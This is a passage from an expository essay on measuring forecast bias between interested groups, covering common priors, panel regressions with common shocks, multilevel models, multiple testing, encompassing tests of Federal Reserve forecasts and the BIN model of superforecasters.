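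Anyone comparing groups on dates should therefore convert each answer into years from the day of the survey, take logarithms and then average. Comparing the groups' median answers is also reasonable. Taking logarithms removes the gap exactly only if each person's uncertainty is symmetric on that scale, which it won't be for someone who thinks the event may never happen. It is better still to ask for the probability that the event happens by 2030, 2040 and 2060. A probability is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens by that year and 0 if it doesn't, so the law applies to it directly. Reporting medians also cannot explain why a better-informed group's average date is earlier than everyone else's, since in this derivation extra information makes the average later.

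### Can rational people start from different priors?

Suppose there are many outcomes, the forecasts are means, and the growers' forecasts are still six dollars higher. Then at least one group is wrong on average, whatever its priors. It is less clear whether that group reasoned badly or only started from an unlucky belief that evidence has not yet corrected. If rational people must share a prior, a lasting gap between groups that have seen the same outcomes shows that someone has been irrational, but otherwise it shows only that someone is mistaken.

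Economists call the first position the common-prior assumption. The game theorist John Harsanyi defended it in the 1960s, arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Any difference must then come from a difference in information. Most economic theory about people with different information makes this assumption, usually without comment. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why. The standard theory of choice derives both a person's tastes and their probabilities from their decisions, yet economists treat tastes as personal and probabilities as shared. One answer is that outcomes can be evidence against a probability but not against a taste.

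Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. The proof again uses averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that a grower puts the chance of a poor harvest at 70 percent and a miller puts it at 40 percent. In every situation compatible with what they openly share, the grower's figure is 70 percent, whatever his private evidence, so the average over all these situations is 70 percent. The same reasoning from the miller's side gives 40 percent. But under a single prior, the chance of a poor harvest over that set of situations is one number, so the two figures must be equal.

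Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior, treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and says one third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, since three heads in four tosses also gives two thirds. But if they keep exchanging revised figures, the two figures must eventually become equal.

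The law of iterated expectations allows growers and millers to differ every season as long as the differences cancel out. The theorem goes further and implies that people with a common prior should not differ at all once they openly know and trust each other's forecasts. The Japanese exporters saw the other industries' forecasts throughout and still expected a weaker yen. But they may not have trusted those forecasts, and the theorem does not apply to people who suspect each other of bluffing.

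Public disagreement is so common that many people take the theorem as a reason to reject its premise of common priors. Morris argued that common priors would make it impossible for people to disagree publicly about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time, so their priors must differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes a parallel in financial markets. In theory, two people's valuations of an asset become identical as soon as it is common knowledge that they want to trade it, so unequal information alone cannot easily explain large stock exchanges.

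Aumann anticipated the objection but did not think it conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence. He reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may ignore information because it is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. If so, a lasting disagreement between exporters and importers would be evidence of bias rather than of different priors.

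Lederman gives another reply in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. The proof implicitly assumes it is common knowledge which prior people share, that everyone updates by Bayes' rule and only on true propositions, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructs cases in which these assumptions are true but not common knowledge, and people can openly disagree despite sharing a prior. Two scientists with the same training might do so if each is unsure how the other was taught to weigh evidence. So public disagreement alone does not prove that priors differ. This reply has less force against the averaging argument for a zero gap, which requires each group to forecast correctly season after season but does not require the groups to know anything about each other.

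Other critics doubt that the common prior assumption means anything. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that if the prior is only a device for describing people's present beliefs about each other, the earlier stage at which they supposedly held it is meaningless, and so is the claim that they shared it. A grower and a miller, for example, never met at a stage before either knew anything about wheat. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, similarly finds Aumann's defence purely formal.

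Defenders have answered by restating the assumption in terms of what people believe now. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) and *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (Samet, 1998) both do this. Samet starts with the growers' expected price, takes the millers' expectation of that figure, then the growers' expectation of the result, and continues indefinitely. A common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity, it is common knowledge that all such chains converge to the same value, whichever group comes first. In the example with the fields, the chains for the price all converge to 210. If the growers openly expected 220 and the millers 214, with no private information on either side, one chain would stay at 220 and the other at 214, so the two groups could not have a common prior.

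The definition is meaningful, but no questionnaire could fully apply it. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that any finite number of levels of people's beliefs about each other's beliefs is compatible with a common prior, provided that they agree on which situations are possible. A survey that asked growers what millers expect, and what millers think growers expect, could therefore never establish that their priors differ.

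The argument most relevant to interested groups concerns where priors come from. Suppose a grower admits that he would expect cheaper wheat if he had been born into a family of millers, and also that his family has no influence on the price of wheat. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) argues that he cannot consistently keep his prior. He would have to believe that his prior could have been different only in circumstances where the chances of expensive wheat were different too. People who agree sufficiently about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same priors. A critic can reply that the grower has to judge the origins of his beliefs from some starting point, and that any starting point has a history. That reply may protect a person's deepest assumptions, but it is a weak defence of a belief that the person would have dropped after changing employers,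 unless the job also supplied evidence.

Neither side has a conclusive proof, so a lasting gap alone does not show that anyone is irrational. But different priors become a less plausible explanation for the gap as outcomes accumulate. In the example with 20 imaginary harvests, if the gap had not narrowed after 60 real ones, at least one group would not be learning from the prices as it should.

Different priors also don't justify a change of mind that people could have predicted. If an engineer expects a year at a frontier lab to move her AGI forecast five years earlier, then by the law of iterated expectations her forecast should already be five years earlier, whatever her prior. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst agrees that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarization irrational, regardless of people's background beliefs. He thinks it can still be rational, but he has to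 reject those assumptions to defend that view.

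## Estimating a group gap and its uncertainty

A lasting gap needs explaining only if it is larger than chance would produce. In the panel of growers and millers, everyone answered on every date, so the gap was a simple average. Real panels have missing answers and changing members, and one surprise can cause errors in all the forecasts made on a date. The usual standard error formula then understates the uncertainty in a group's bias and can overstate the uncertainty in the gap between groups.

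### An effect for every date and question

Suppose the growers forecast six dollars above the millers in two surveys. In the first, the millers expect 200 dollars and the growers 206, and eight growers and two millers reply. The price of wheat then rises. In the second survey, the millers expect 240 dollars and the growers 246, and two growers and eight millers reply. Across both surveys, the growers' answers average 214 dollars and the millers' answers average 232. The growers' forecasts therefore seem to be 18 dollars lower than the millers', although they were six dollars higher in each survey.

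A regression avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question on the same date:

F(i,q,t) = d(q,t) + G·D(i) + e(i,q,t)

F(i,q,t) is forecaster *i*'s answer to question q on date t, and d(q,t) is a separate number for each question on each date. D(i) is 1 for a grower and 0 for a miller, so G is the group gap, and e is the remainder. In the example, the regression gives 200 and 240 for d and 6 for G. With more than two groups, every group but one gets its own indicator, and each coefficient is that group's gap from the group left out. If the questions use different units, the analyst should estimate a gap for each question or put the answers on one scale first, because otherwise the question with the widest spread will dominate the estimate.

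d(q,t) absorbs the outcome, so the regression gives the same G for forecast errors as for forecasts and cannot estimate how far a group is from the truth. To estimate that, the analyst has to average the group's errors across dates, and the common shocks then affect the estimate again.

### Why a gap is easier to estimate than a bias

Suppose that on each date a common shock with a standard deviation of 5 dollars moves everybody's error, and each forecaster's own noise has a standard deviation of 2. There are nine growers, five millers and 51 independent dates. The variances are:

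growers' average error: (5² + 2²/9) / 51 = 0.499

gap: (2²/9 + 2²/5) / 51 = 0.024

Their square roots are the standard errors, 0.71 for the growers' average error and 0.16 for the gap. Averaging over nine growers shrinks the noise but not the shock, which all nine share. Even with 900 growers, the 0.71 would only fall to 0.70. The shock does not affect the gap, because it cancels out.

| | Correct standard error | Treating every answer as independent |
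|---|---|---|
| Growers' average error | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Treating the growers' 459 answers as independent observations overstates the evidence for an average error and understates the evidence for a gap. An average error of one dollar would get a t-statistic of 4.0 instead of the correct 1.4, and a gap of half a dollar would get 1.2 instead of 3.2.

The cancellation is complete only if both groups react equally to news that arrives before the survey. If such news typically moves the growers' forecasts a dollar more or a dollar less than the millers', the standard error of the gap rises to 0.21.

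Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, brought this problem into tests of individual forecasters. Keane and Runkle call a forecast rational if nobody could have predicted its error from what the forecaster knew at the time. Earlier studies had mostly rejected rationality, often after treating forecasters' errors as unrelated to each other. Keane and Runkle used an estimator that lets them be correlated. In its simplest form, for forecasters *i* and *j* on the same date,

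covariance of e(i,t) and e(j,t) = V if *i* = *j*, and C if *i* ≠ *j*

The variance of an average over N forecasters and T dates is then [C + (V − C)/N] / T. In the wheat example, V is 29 and C is 25, so doubling the number of forecasters hardly reduces the variance. If C were zero, it would help as much as doubling the number of dates.

With this correction, Keane and Runkle did not reject the rationality of professional forecasts of US prices. The correction may not fully explain this result, because they also made three other changes. They used individual forecasts instead of averages, chose professionals with an economic incentive to answer accurately, and compared the forecasts with the price figures first published rather than with later revisions. A revision does not change the gap between two groups that forecast the same figure, although it can change each group's estimated bias.

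Common shocks are easy to see in the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey of economists. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found that in about half of the surveys, most errors in forecasting the Treasury bill rate had the same sign. This was even more common for the long-term bond rate and the yen. Shocks also affect more than one question at a time. Errors in the two interest rates had a correlation of 0.66, so for estimating a bias, those two questions are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Errors in the exchange rate were almost unrelated to errors in either interest rate, so adding the exchange rate question provides much more evidence than adding a second interest rate.

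### When one date resembles the next

The 51 dates in the example were independent, but in many surveys this month's error resembles last month's. If the correlation between neighboring dates is ρ and it fades geometrically, then T dates are worth about

T × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 51 dates are worth 17. The standard error of the growers' average error rises from 0.71 to 1.22, and if the gap is equally persistent, its standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.27.

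Overlapping horizons produce such correlation even if every forecaster is rational. Twice a month, the Tokyo survey asked for forecasts six months ahead. Each forecast covered 12 half-month periods, 11 of which the next forecast also covered, so a surprise in any of those 11 affected the errors of both forecasts. If the surprises in each half month are independent and of similar size, the 51 surveys provide about as much information as 26 independent dates at the one-month horizon, nine at three months and between four and five at six months.

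Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, built this overlap into a model of the errors. Their panel has three dimensions, because each forecaster predicts several target dates and predicts each one repeatedly as it approaches. Written with the sign used here, the decomposition is

e(i,t,h) = φ(i) + λ(t,h) + ε(i,t,h)

for forecaster *i*, target date *t* and horizon *h*. φ(i) is the forecaster's constant, ε is individual noise, and λ(t,h) is the sum of the common shocks that strike between the forecast and the target date. A forecast made 12 months ahead and one made three months ahead share the last three months of shocks. If monthly shocks are equally large, this alone gives their λ terms a correlation of 0.5.

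Pesaran and Weale (2005) explain in *Survey Expectations* that the third dimension matters because people who are optimistic about growth in the near future are likely to be optimistic about the more distant future too. An analyst who treated those two forecasts as separate evidence of optimism would count the same φ(i) twice. Davies and Lahiri estimate the model by the generalized method of moments, which allows errors to be correlated across forecasters, target dates and horizons at once.

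An analyst can also use the model to measure news before anyone knows the outcome. When a forecaster revises a prediction for the same target date, the outcome and φ(i) cancel, leaving the news and some noise. Averaging the revisions over many forecasters removes most of the noise. But a single φ(i) for all horizons would not fit the Japanese exporters, whose bias grew with the horizon, so they would need a separate constant for each horizon.

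A simpler remedy for overlap is to use only forecasts whose windows do not overlap, as Dominguez did in a study of currency forecasts that Pesaran and Weale describe, but this throws away data. Another, which Newey and West published in 1987, keeps every date and widens the standard error according to how strongly errors one, two or more dates apart are correlated, giving less weight to longer intervals. It works poorly when the sample contains only four or five separate windows, because that is too little data to estimate how long the correlation lasts.

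### Whether the forecasters can be pooled

Suppose wheat costs 200 dollars on half of the dates and 210 on the others. A grower always forecasts nine dollars too high and a miller nine dollars too low. Each person's error is constant, so regressing the price on either one's forecasts gives a slope of 1. Their average forecast is always right, which hides both biases. If the analyst puts all the forecasts into one regression, the slope falls to 0.24, because most of the variation in the forecasts now comes from the difference between the two people. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that the forecasters cannot follow the price.

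Averaging forecasts can also make rational forecasters look irrational. Suppose the price will be 210 dollars plus the effects of the northern and southern harvests, and two growers have each inspected a different region. If both harvests are poor and each adds 10 dollars, both growers forecast 220, but the price is 230. Neither grower could have done better alone, yet the average forecast rises only half as much as the price. Economists call this private information bias. It distorts a regression of the price on the average forecast, but not the average error, which is still zero across good and poor harvests.

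Bonham and Cohen (2001), in *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, asked when either shortcut is safe. For each forecaster, the test regression is

outcome(t) − F(i,t) = α(i) + β(i)·F(i,t) + error(i,t)

where an unbiased forecaster has α and β both equal to zero. Microhomogeneity means that all forecasters have the same α and the same β. Bonham and Cohen estimated the equations jointly, allowing for errors correlated across forecasters, and tested whether the coefficients could be equal. They showed that microhomogeneity makes both shortcuts valid when outcomes wander without returning to a fixed level and the forecasts wander with them.

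They rejected microhomogeneity for several variables forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the US survey that Keane and Runkle had used. They concluded that, for those variables, an analyst can test for bias only one forecaster at a time. Keane and Runkle's correction to the standard errors properly measures the uncertainty of a pooled estimate, but it cannot reveal opposite biases that cancel, such as a grower's and a miller's.

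A group comparison needs a similar test, like Ito's, of whether the groups differ in their constants or in their reactions to recent changes. It adds one term to the regression, in which Δp(t) is the latest price change:

F(i,t) = d(t) + G·D(i) + B·D(i)·Δp(t) + e(i,t)

If G is zero and B is not, the groups differ only in how they react to price changes. The traders who added 60 percent of the latest price change to the millers' forecast have a B of 0.6 and a G of zero. Many analysts subtract the sample average from a variable before using it. Prices rose by 10 dollars on average in the traders' first year, so after this subtraction the same data give a G of 6. Both results are correct, because G is the gap when the variable equals zero, and zero now means a rise of 10 dollars. Testing for a constant gap that would remain when prices don't change requires the original price change, without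 the average subtracted. If prices rise by about the same amount before every survey, the data can hardly separate G from B.

### How far nine forecasters represent a group

The standard error of 0.16 applies to those particular nine growers and five millers. If the question is whether growers in general forecast higher than millers, there is another source of luck, because a different nine might have had different individual constants. A multilevel model allows for this by treating the forecasters as a sample from their group:

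F(i,q,t) = d(q,t) + G·D(i) + a(i) + u(i,q,t)

The noise u has standard deviation σ, and the individual constants a(i) vary around zero with standard deviation τ. Without the assumption that the individual constants center on zero, the regression could not separate them from the group's constant, because adding a dollar to each member's constant and subtracting a dollar from the group's would fit the data equally well.

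With τ at 1 dollar and σ at 2, the variance of the gap in the wheat example is

1² × (1/9 + 1/5) + 2² × (1/9 + 1/5) / 51 = 0.311 + 0.024

and the standard error is 0.58, almost four times the earlier figure. The first term does not contain the number of dates. With 5,100 surveys of the same 14 people, the standard error would still be 0.56, so only more forecasters would help.

This weakens Ito's result somewhat. The gap between his nine exporters and five importers at one month was 1.162 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 6.73, but that calculation did not allow for differences between firms in the same industry. With those differences included, the gap would remain two standard errors from zero only if the standard deviation of firms' constants within an industry were less than about one percentage point. Ito could not estimate this spread because he had no individual answers by industry.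 The most extreme of the 44 firms was less than three points above the panel, which is compatible with a spread somewhat above or below one point. The evidence that these nine exporters leaned toward a weak yen is therefore stronger than the evidence that Japanese exporters generally did.

The multilevel model also estimates each forecaster's constant. It multiplies the forecaster's average distance from the group by τ² / (τ² + σ²/T), which is smaller for people who have answered fewer surveys. In the wheat example, a grower who has averaged three dollars above the others gets an estimated constant of 1.5 dollars after four surveys and 2.8 dollars after 51. All this requires individual answers. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reviews two large surveys that make their data public, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and its European Central Bank counterpart.

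With very small groups, it is hard to distinguish a real gap from luck by any method. For significance at the 5% level, a t-statistic should exceed about 2.18 with 14 forecasters and 2.78 with six, rather than 1.96. The analyst can also check the gap by shuffling the group labels. This involves calculating each forecaster's average distance from the panel, then counting how many ways of dividing the forecasters into groups of the same sizes would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. There are 2,002 ways to divide 14 people into groups of nine and five, but only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. Even if all three growers are above all three millers, luck would produce that result one time in 20.

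Forecasters who work for the same employer may share its outlook. Ten engineers from one company may provide little more evidence about engineers than two would, so the model needs another level for employers.

### People who leave and answers that stand out

Including an effect for each date corrects for changes in how many growers and millers reply, but not for changes in which growers reply. Suppose three growers forecast 0, 6 and 12 dollars above the millers. If the grower with the highest forecast stops answering halfway through, the average gap falls from 6 dollars to 3 even though nobody has changed their view. To see whether a group's views have changed, the analyst should compare the answers of people who replied on both dates.

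The *Wall Street Journal*'s panel had 12 economists in January 1982 and 55 in July 2002, with considerable turnover. For several of their tests, Mitchell and Pearce kept only the 33 economists who had made at least 20 forecasts. This rule ensures enough data on each person, but because the survey was twice-yearly, it also selects people who kept answering for at least ten years. An economist with a poor record might lose the job that earned the invitation or decline to take part, even though the newspaper did not choose its panel by past performance. If growers with large errors leave and millers with large errors stay, the remaining sample will make growers look more accurate than they are. A multilevel model reduces this problem because it can include people who answered only a few times, but it does not remove the problem if people's reasons for leaving are connected with the forecasts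 they would have made later.

A single data-entry error can affect the estimated gap more than years of real disagreement between forecasters. If someone enters 2,120 dollars instead of 212 for one grower on one of the 51 dates, the estimated gap between the nine growers and the millers rises by more than four dollars.

A sincere but extreme member is a harder case. Suppose eight growers agree with the millers and the ninth always forecasts 54 dollars higher. The mean gap is six dollars, but the gap between the groups' medians is zero. Removing the ninth grower reduces the mean gap to zero, while removing any one of the others raises it to 6.75 dollars. The ninth grower's forecasts belong in the data, but they do not support a claim about growers in general. The analyst should report both the mean and the median gap, and should set the rule for discarding impossible answers before seeing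 which group it affects.

### Searching for a group that leans

An analyst can divide a panel by industry, employer, age, country, seniority, education, or any combination of these. If none of 20 independent divisions has a real gap, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a significant gap at the 5 percent level. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each gap has to be significant at the 0.25 percent level, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.

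Ito's table of leans contains 18 tests, for six groups at three horizons. Eight of the t-statistics are above 2 in absolute value, while chance alone would produce about one. Seven of the eight are above 3, including all three for the exporters, so only the trading companies' lean at six months loses significance after the correction for multiple tests.

Counting how many forecasters fail a test for bias can mislead when the same shocks affect many of them. Mitchell and Pearce tested whether each of 33 economists had an average error of zero in forecasting the Treasury bill rate, and found bias in seven at the 5 percent level. If none were biased, one or two would be expected to fail by chance, and seven or more would fail only about one time in a thousand if the tests were independent. But most of the economists erred in the same direction on many dates, so one long fall in interest rates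 could make several unbiased forecasters fail together.

Individual constants create a more serious problem for an analyst who searches for groups that differ. In the example of nine growers and five millers, the individual constants have a standard deviation of one dollar. If the analyst instead splits these 14 people into nine and five by something irrelevant, such as whether their street number is odd, the two groups will still differ, because no two people have the same constant, and the gap will be the same on every date. With the standard error of 0.16, about 60 percent of such splits would be significant at the 5 percent level. Later surveys of the same people won't reveal the mistake, because their constants persist. The analyst needs either the larger standard error from the multilevel model or a new set of forecasters.

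A real gap between groups may also come from some other difference between their members. Pesaran and Weale describe a study by Dominitz and Manski of Americans' expectations for the stock market, in which men were more optimistic than women, young people more than old people, and educated people more than others. If the technology company employees in a panel are mostly young, educated men, some of their optimism may have nothing to do with their employer. Adding age, sex and education to the regression shows how much of the gap remains among people who are similar in those respects, if each group contains enough people of each kind.

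### The order of work

The order matters because each choice is easier to bend once the gap is visible.

1. Write down the groups, the direction in which each group's interests point, the questions and horizons to be tested, and the rule for impossible answers.
2. Count how many forecasters, employers and separate target periods the panel contains. If a group has three members or the surveys cover one long event, more elaborate statistics will not help.
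3. Plot every forecaster's answers by date, correct entry errors, and check who joined and who left.
4. Estimate the gap with an effect for every date and question, first for each horizon separately.
5. Let the groups react differently to recent news, and see whether a constant remains.
6. Fit the multilevel model, with a level for employers if colleagues may share a view, and allow for correlation between neighboring dates.
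7. Repeat the estimate with medians, without each forecaster in turn, and with only those who answered throughout.
8. Correct for the number of comparisons, including those that turned up nothing, and test any division that emerged from the data on new forecasters.
9. Where outcomes exist, estimate each group's average error separately, with a standard error that includes the common shocks.

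## Telling bias from knowledge once outcomes are known

Once an analyst knows the outcomes, each group's average error is easy to calculate. Forecasts from a group with a large average error can still be useful, because the people with the most to gain from an outcome often know the most about it.

### Biased insiders and unbiased outsiders

Suppose the engineers who build a technology and a group of outside analysts both forecast the year in which it will reach each of a series of milestones. The engineers' forecasts are two years too early on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of one year. The analysts' forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of three years. The mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors.

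| | Average error | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | After removing the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 2 years too early | 1 year | 2² + 1² = 5 | 1 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 3 years | 0² + 3² = 9 | 9 |

The biased group is more accurate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the insiders' dates are too early for about 98 percent of milestones. A reader who could consult only one group should still choose the insiders, unless their constant bias were larger than 2.8 years. A reader who knows about the bias can also add two years to each of the insiders' dates, which reduces their mean squared error from 5 to 1. The outsiders' errors have no constant part, so no such adjustment would help them.

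### Regressing outcomes on both forecasts

The table does not tell us whether the outsiders know anything that the insiders do not. An analyst can find out by regressing the outcomes on both groups' forecasts:

outcome = α + β(I) × insiders' forecast + β(O) × outsiders' forecast + error

If the insiders know everything the outsiders know, and their only fault is the two-year bias, then α is 2, β(I) is 1 and β(O) is 0. The best forecast is then the insiders' date plus two years. The outsiders' date adds nothing, so economists say that the insiders' forecast encompasses the outsiders'. If each group knows something the other does not, both forecasts get some weight. When the two groups' errors are independent and the dates vary much more than the errors do, the weights are about 0.9 for the insiders and 0.1 for the outsiders, and combining the forecasts reduces the mean squared error to 0.9.

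A constant bias does not affect these weights, because moving all the insiders' dates by two years changes only the intercept, α. But the intercept does not always equal the bias. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.8, because the insiders' two-year bias is multiplied by their weight of 0.9. If neither group's forecasts follow the outcomes, both weights are zero and the intercept is the average outcome. The insiders' average error is therefore still the better measure of their bias.

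A simpler version makes the two weights add up to 1:

outcome − outsiders' forecast = α + β × (insiders' forecast − outsiders' forecast) + error

Here β is the weight on the insiders' forecast. A constant gap between the two groups' forecasts cannot explain why the outsiders miss by more on some questions than on others, so β depends only on how the gap varies from question to question. In the example, the insiders' dates are usually two years earlier than the outsiders'. If the insiders forecast 2034 for one milestone and the outsiders forecast 2040, two of the six years are the usual bias and the other four are new information, so the best forecast is 2036.

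### The Federal Reserve and private forecasters

Economists have used this regression to test whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, knows more about inflation than private forecasters do. Its staff makes forecasts before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, and the bank keeps them secret for about five years. In *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, Romer and Romer (1996) compared the staff's forecasts up to 1991 with those from three private sources: the Blue Chip survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms; the company Data Resources; and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They estimated the following weights on the Fed's inflation forecast.

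| Quarters ahead | Against Blue Chip | Against Data Resources | Against the Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

All of these except the 0.16 are statistically significant. A weight of 1 means that when the two forecasts differed, inflation differed from the private forecast by the full gap between them on average, so someone who had both could ignore the private one. A weight above 1 means that inflation ended up even further in the Fed's direction. When the weight is close to 1, the intercept is roughly the Fed's own average error. The intercepts were positive about as often as negative and rarely distinguishable from zero, so the Fed's staff seemed to know more than the private forecasters and to have no constant bias.

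The result held when Romer and Romer left out 1979 to 1984, when inflation fell sharply and the Fed predicted the fall better than others did. It also held when they used the Fed's forecast from a month earlier, which gave the private forecasters more time to collect news. They thought the most likely explanation was that the Fed devotes far more staff to forecasting than any private company. The published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), also reports a considerable advantage for the Fed.

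The Fed's advantage did not last. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, extended the comparison with the Survey of Professional Forecasters to 2001. For inflation a year ahead, the weight on the Fed's forecast fell from 1.57 in 1974–1991 to 0.28 in 1992–2001, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For economic growth a year ahead, it fell from 0.76 to −0.97. The Fed clearly kept its advantage only in forecasting the current quarter.

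Inflation was also calmer in the later period, so there was less to predict. Together, the two forecasts explained 65 percent of the variation in inflation a year ahead before 1992, but only 10 percent afterwards. The Fed's mean squared error at that horizon was still about a third lower than the private forecasters'. A constant error in the private forecasts might account for this, since it would raise their mean squared error, but the regression's intercept would absorb it.

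If the Fed did have an advantage, it may have come from knowing its own plans. The staff's forecasts assume a future path for interest rates, which private forecasters have to guess. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2023), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, used interest rate futures prices to find the dates on which the market expected roughly the right path. The Fed's forecasts for two to four quarters ahead passed the test of encompassing the private ones when only the Fed had the right path, but failed it when both had the right path or both had the wrong one.

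This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A year ahead, the Fed's weight was 0.54 when only the Fed had the right path and 0.61 when the two were in the same position. The test results may differ mainly because the first estimate uses 42 forecasts and the second uses 160, and a larger sample makes it easier to reject a hypothesis. In a separate calculation, Guisinger and colleagues attributed 20 to 30 percent of the difference in mean squared error to knowledge of future policy. The same question arises for a frontier lab, which may forecast its own next model very well because it decides the release date, even if it knows no more than others about AI progress in general.

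Their estimates also show that a large intercept doesn't always mean a large average error. For inflation a year ahead after 1994, the intercept is 2.05, and the weights are −0.19 on the private forecast and 0.10 on the Fed's. Neither group was wrong by two percentage points on average. Because the weights are close to zero, the regression mostly predicts average inflation.

Most recently, *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) found that the staff forecast was less accurate than the private consensus over the 50 outcomes compared, and that adding the staff forecast to public information brought no improvement distinguishable from zero.

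### Bias, information and noise

Forecasting tournaments often ask for the probability of an event rather than a quantity, and this requires a different method. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents one, the BIN model, and introduces it with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters estimate the probability of two heads, which is 25 percent if they know nothing else.

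A forecaster estimating the chance that two fair coin tosses both come up heads will answer 0 or 50 percent after learning the first result. These answers average 25 percent and follow the outcome, so their variation comes from information. A second forecaster also knows the first result but wrongly thinks that heads come up 60 percent of the time. This forecaster will answer 0 or 60 percent, which averages 30 percent, and the extra 5 percentage points are bias. A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. Those answers average 25 percent, like the first forecaster's, but their variation is noise because it has no connection to the outcome.

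For real events, the model imagines a total of all the evidence for and against the event, including evidence that has not appeared yet. This total, Z*, is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The mean of Z* therefore fixes how often such events happen. Each forecaster has an imperfect version of the total, Z, and each group has three parameters:

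bias μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information γ = covariance of Z and Z*

noise δ = variance of Z − γ

Information, γ, runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which would be correct if Z contained no bias or noise. The model requires the assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about them, they would correct for them, and their answers would look like those of a less informed person without bias or noise.

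To compare two groups, the analyst estimates both sets of parameters together from questions that both groups answered. The analyst then replaces one group's parameters with the other's, one at a time, and calculates how much each change improves the expected Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The size of each improvement depends on the order of the changes, so the analyst averages over all six orders.

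Satopää and colleagues applied this to a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2 percent of participants superforecasters and let them work together the next year. The table compares their forecasts with those of untrained individuals on 140 questions, 30 days before the answers were known.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Improvement in expected Brier score |
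|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

Lower noise contributed almost three times as much to the superforecasters' advantage as having more information did. Under the model, they almost certainly had less noise and more information, and there is a 90 percent chance that they had less bias.

Noise can look like bias in probability forecasts because it pulls the average toward 50 percent. The events in this comparison happened about 20 percent of the time. Under the model, a group's average probability is Φ((m + μ) / √(1 + δ)), where m is the mean of Z*, here −0.84. The untrained individuals' average is 37 percent. It would be 32 percent with their bias but no noise, and 28 percent with their noise but no bias. An analyst who treated the whole 17-point error as bias would therefore overestimate the bias.

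About ten days before a question closed, the tournament's superforecasters had more information and less noise than ordinary trained teams, but slightly more bias. The average probability they gave to a change had fallen below the rate at which changes happened. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were giving extreme probabilities to try to win.

The model gives every member of a group the same expected bias, so it cannot identify one extreme member. It also treats the questions as independent. The tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic ice, and forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.12. In simulations with moderate dependence, the model still gave reasonable estimates. Questions about AI progress are likely to be more dependent, since one breakthrough could decide many of them.

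The measured bias also depends on which outcome counts as "yes". Satopää and colleagues recoded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so the bias they measured is a tendency to expect too much change. An analyst looking for interest-linked optimism should instead make "yes" the outcome that benefits the group. Otherwise, a group that overestimates the chance of good outcomes and underestimates the chance of bad ones could appear unbiased, because the two errors can cancel out.

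The percentages in the table refer to the model's expected scores, which may differ from the observed ones. They add up to 47 percent, while the observed Brier score fell by more than half, from 0.19 to 0.08. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which applies the model to forecasts by language models, gives the same warning, though its two figures differ by only one or two percentage points.

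### Correcting a group's forecasts

To use forecasts from a biased group, one can first remove the bias and then combine the forecasts, as *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, so a bias that everyone shares remains in the average unless it is removed first.

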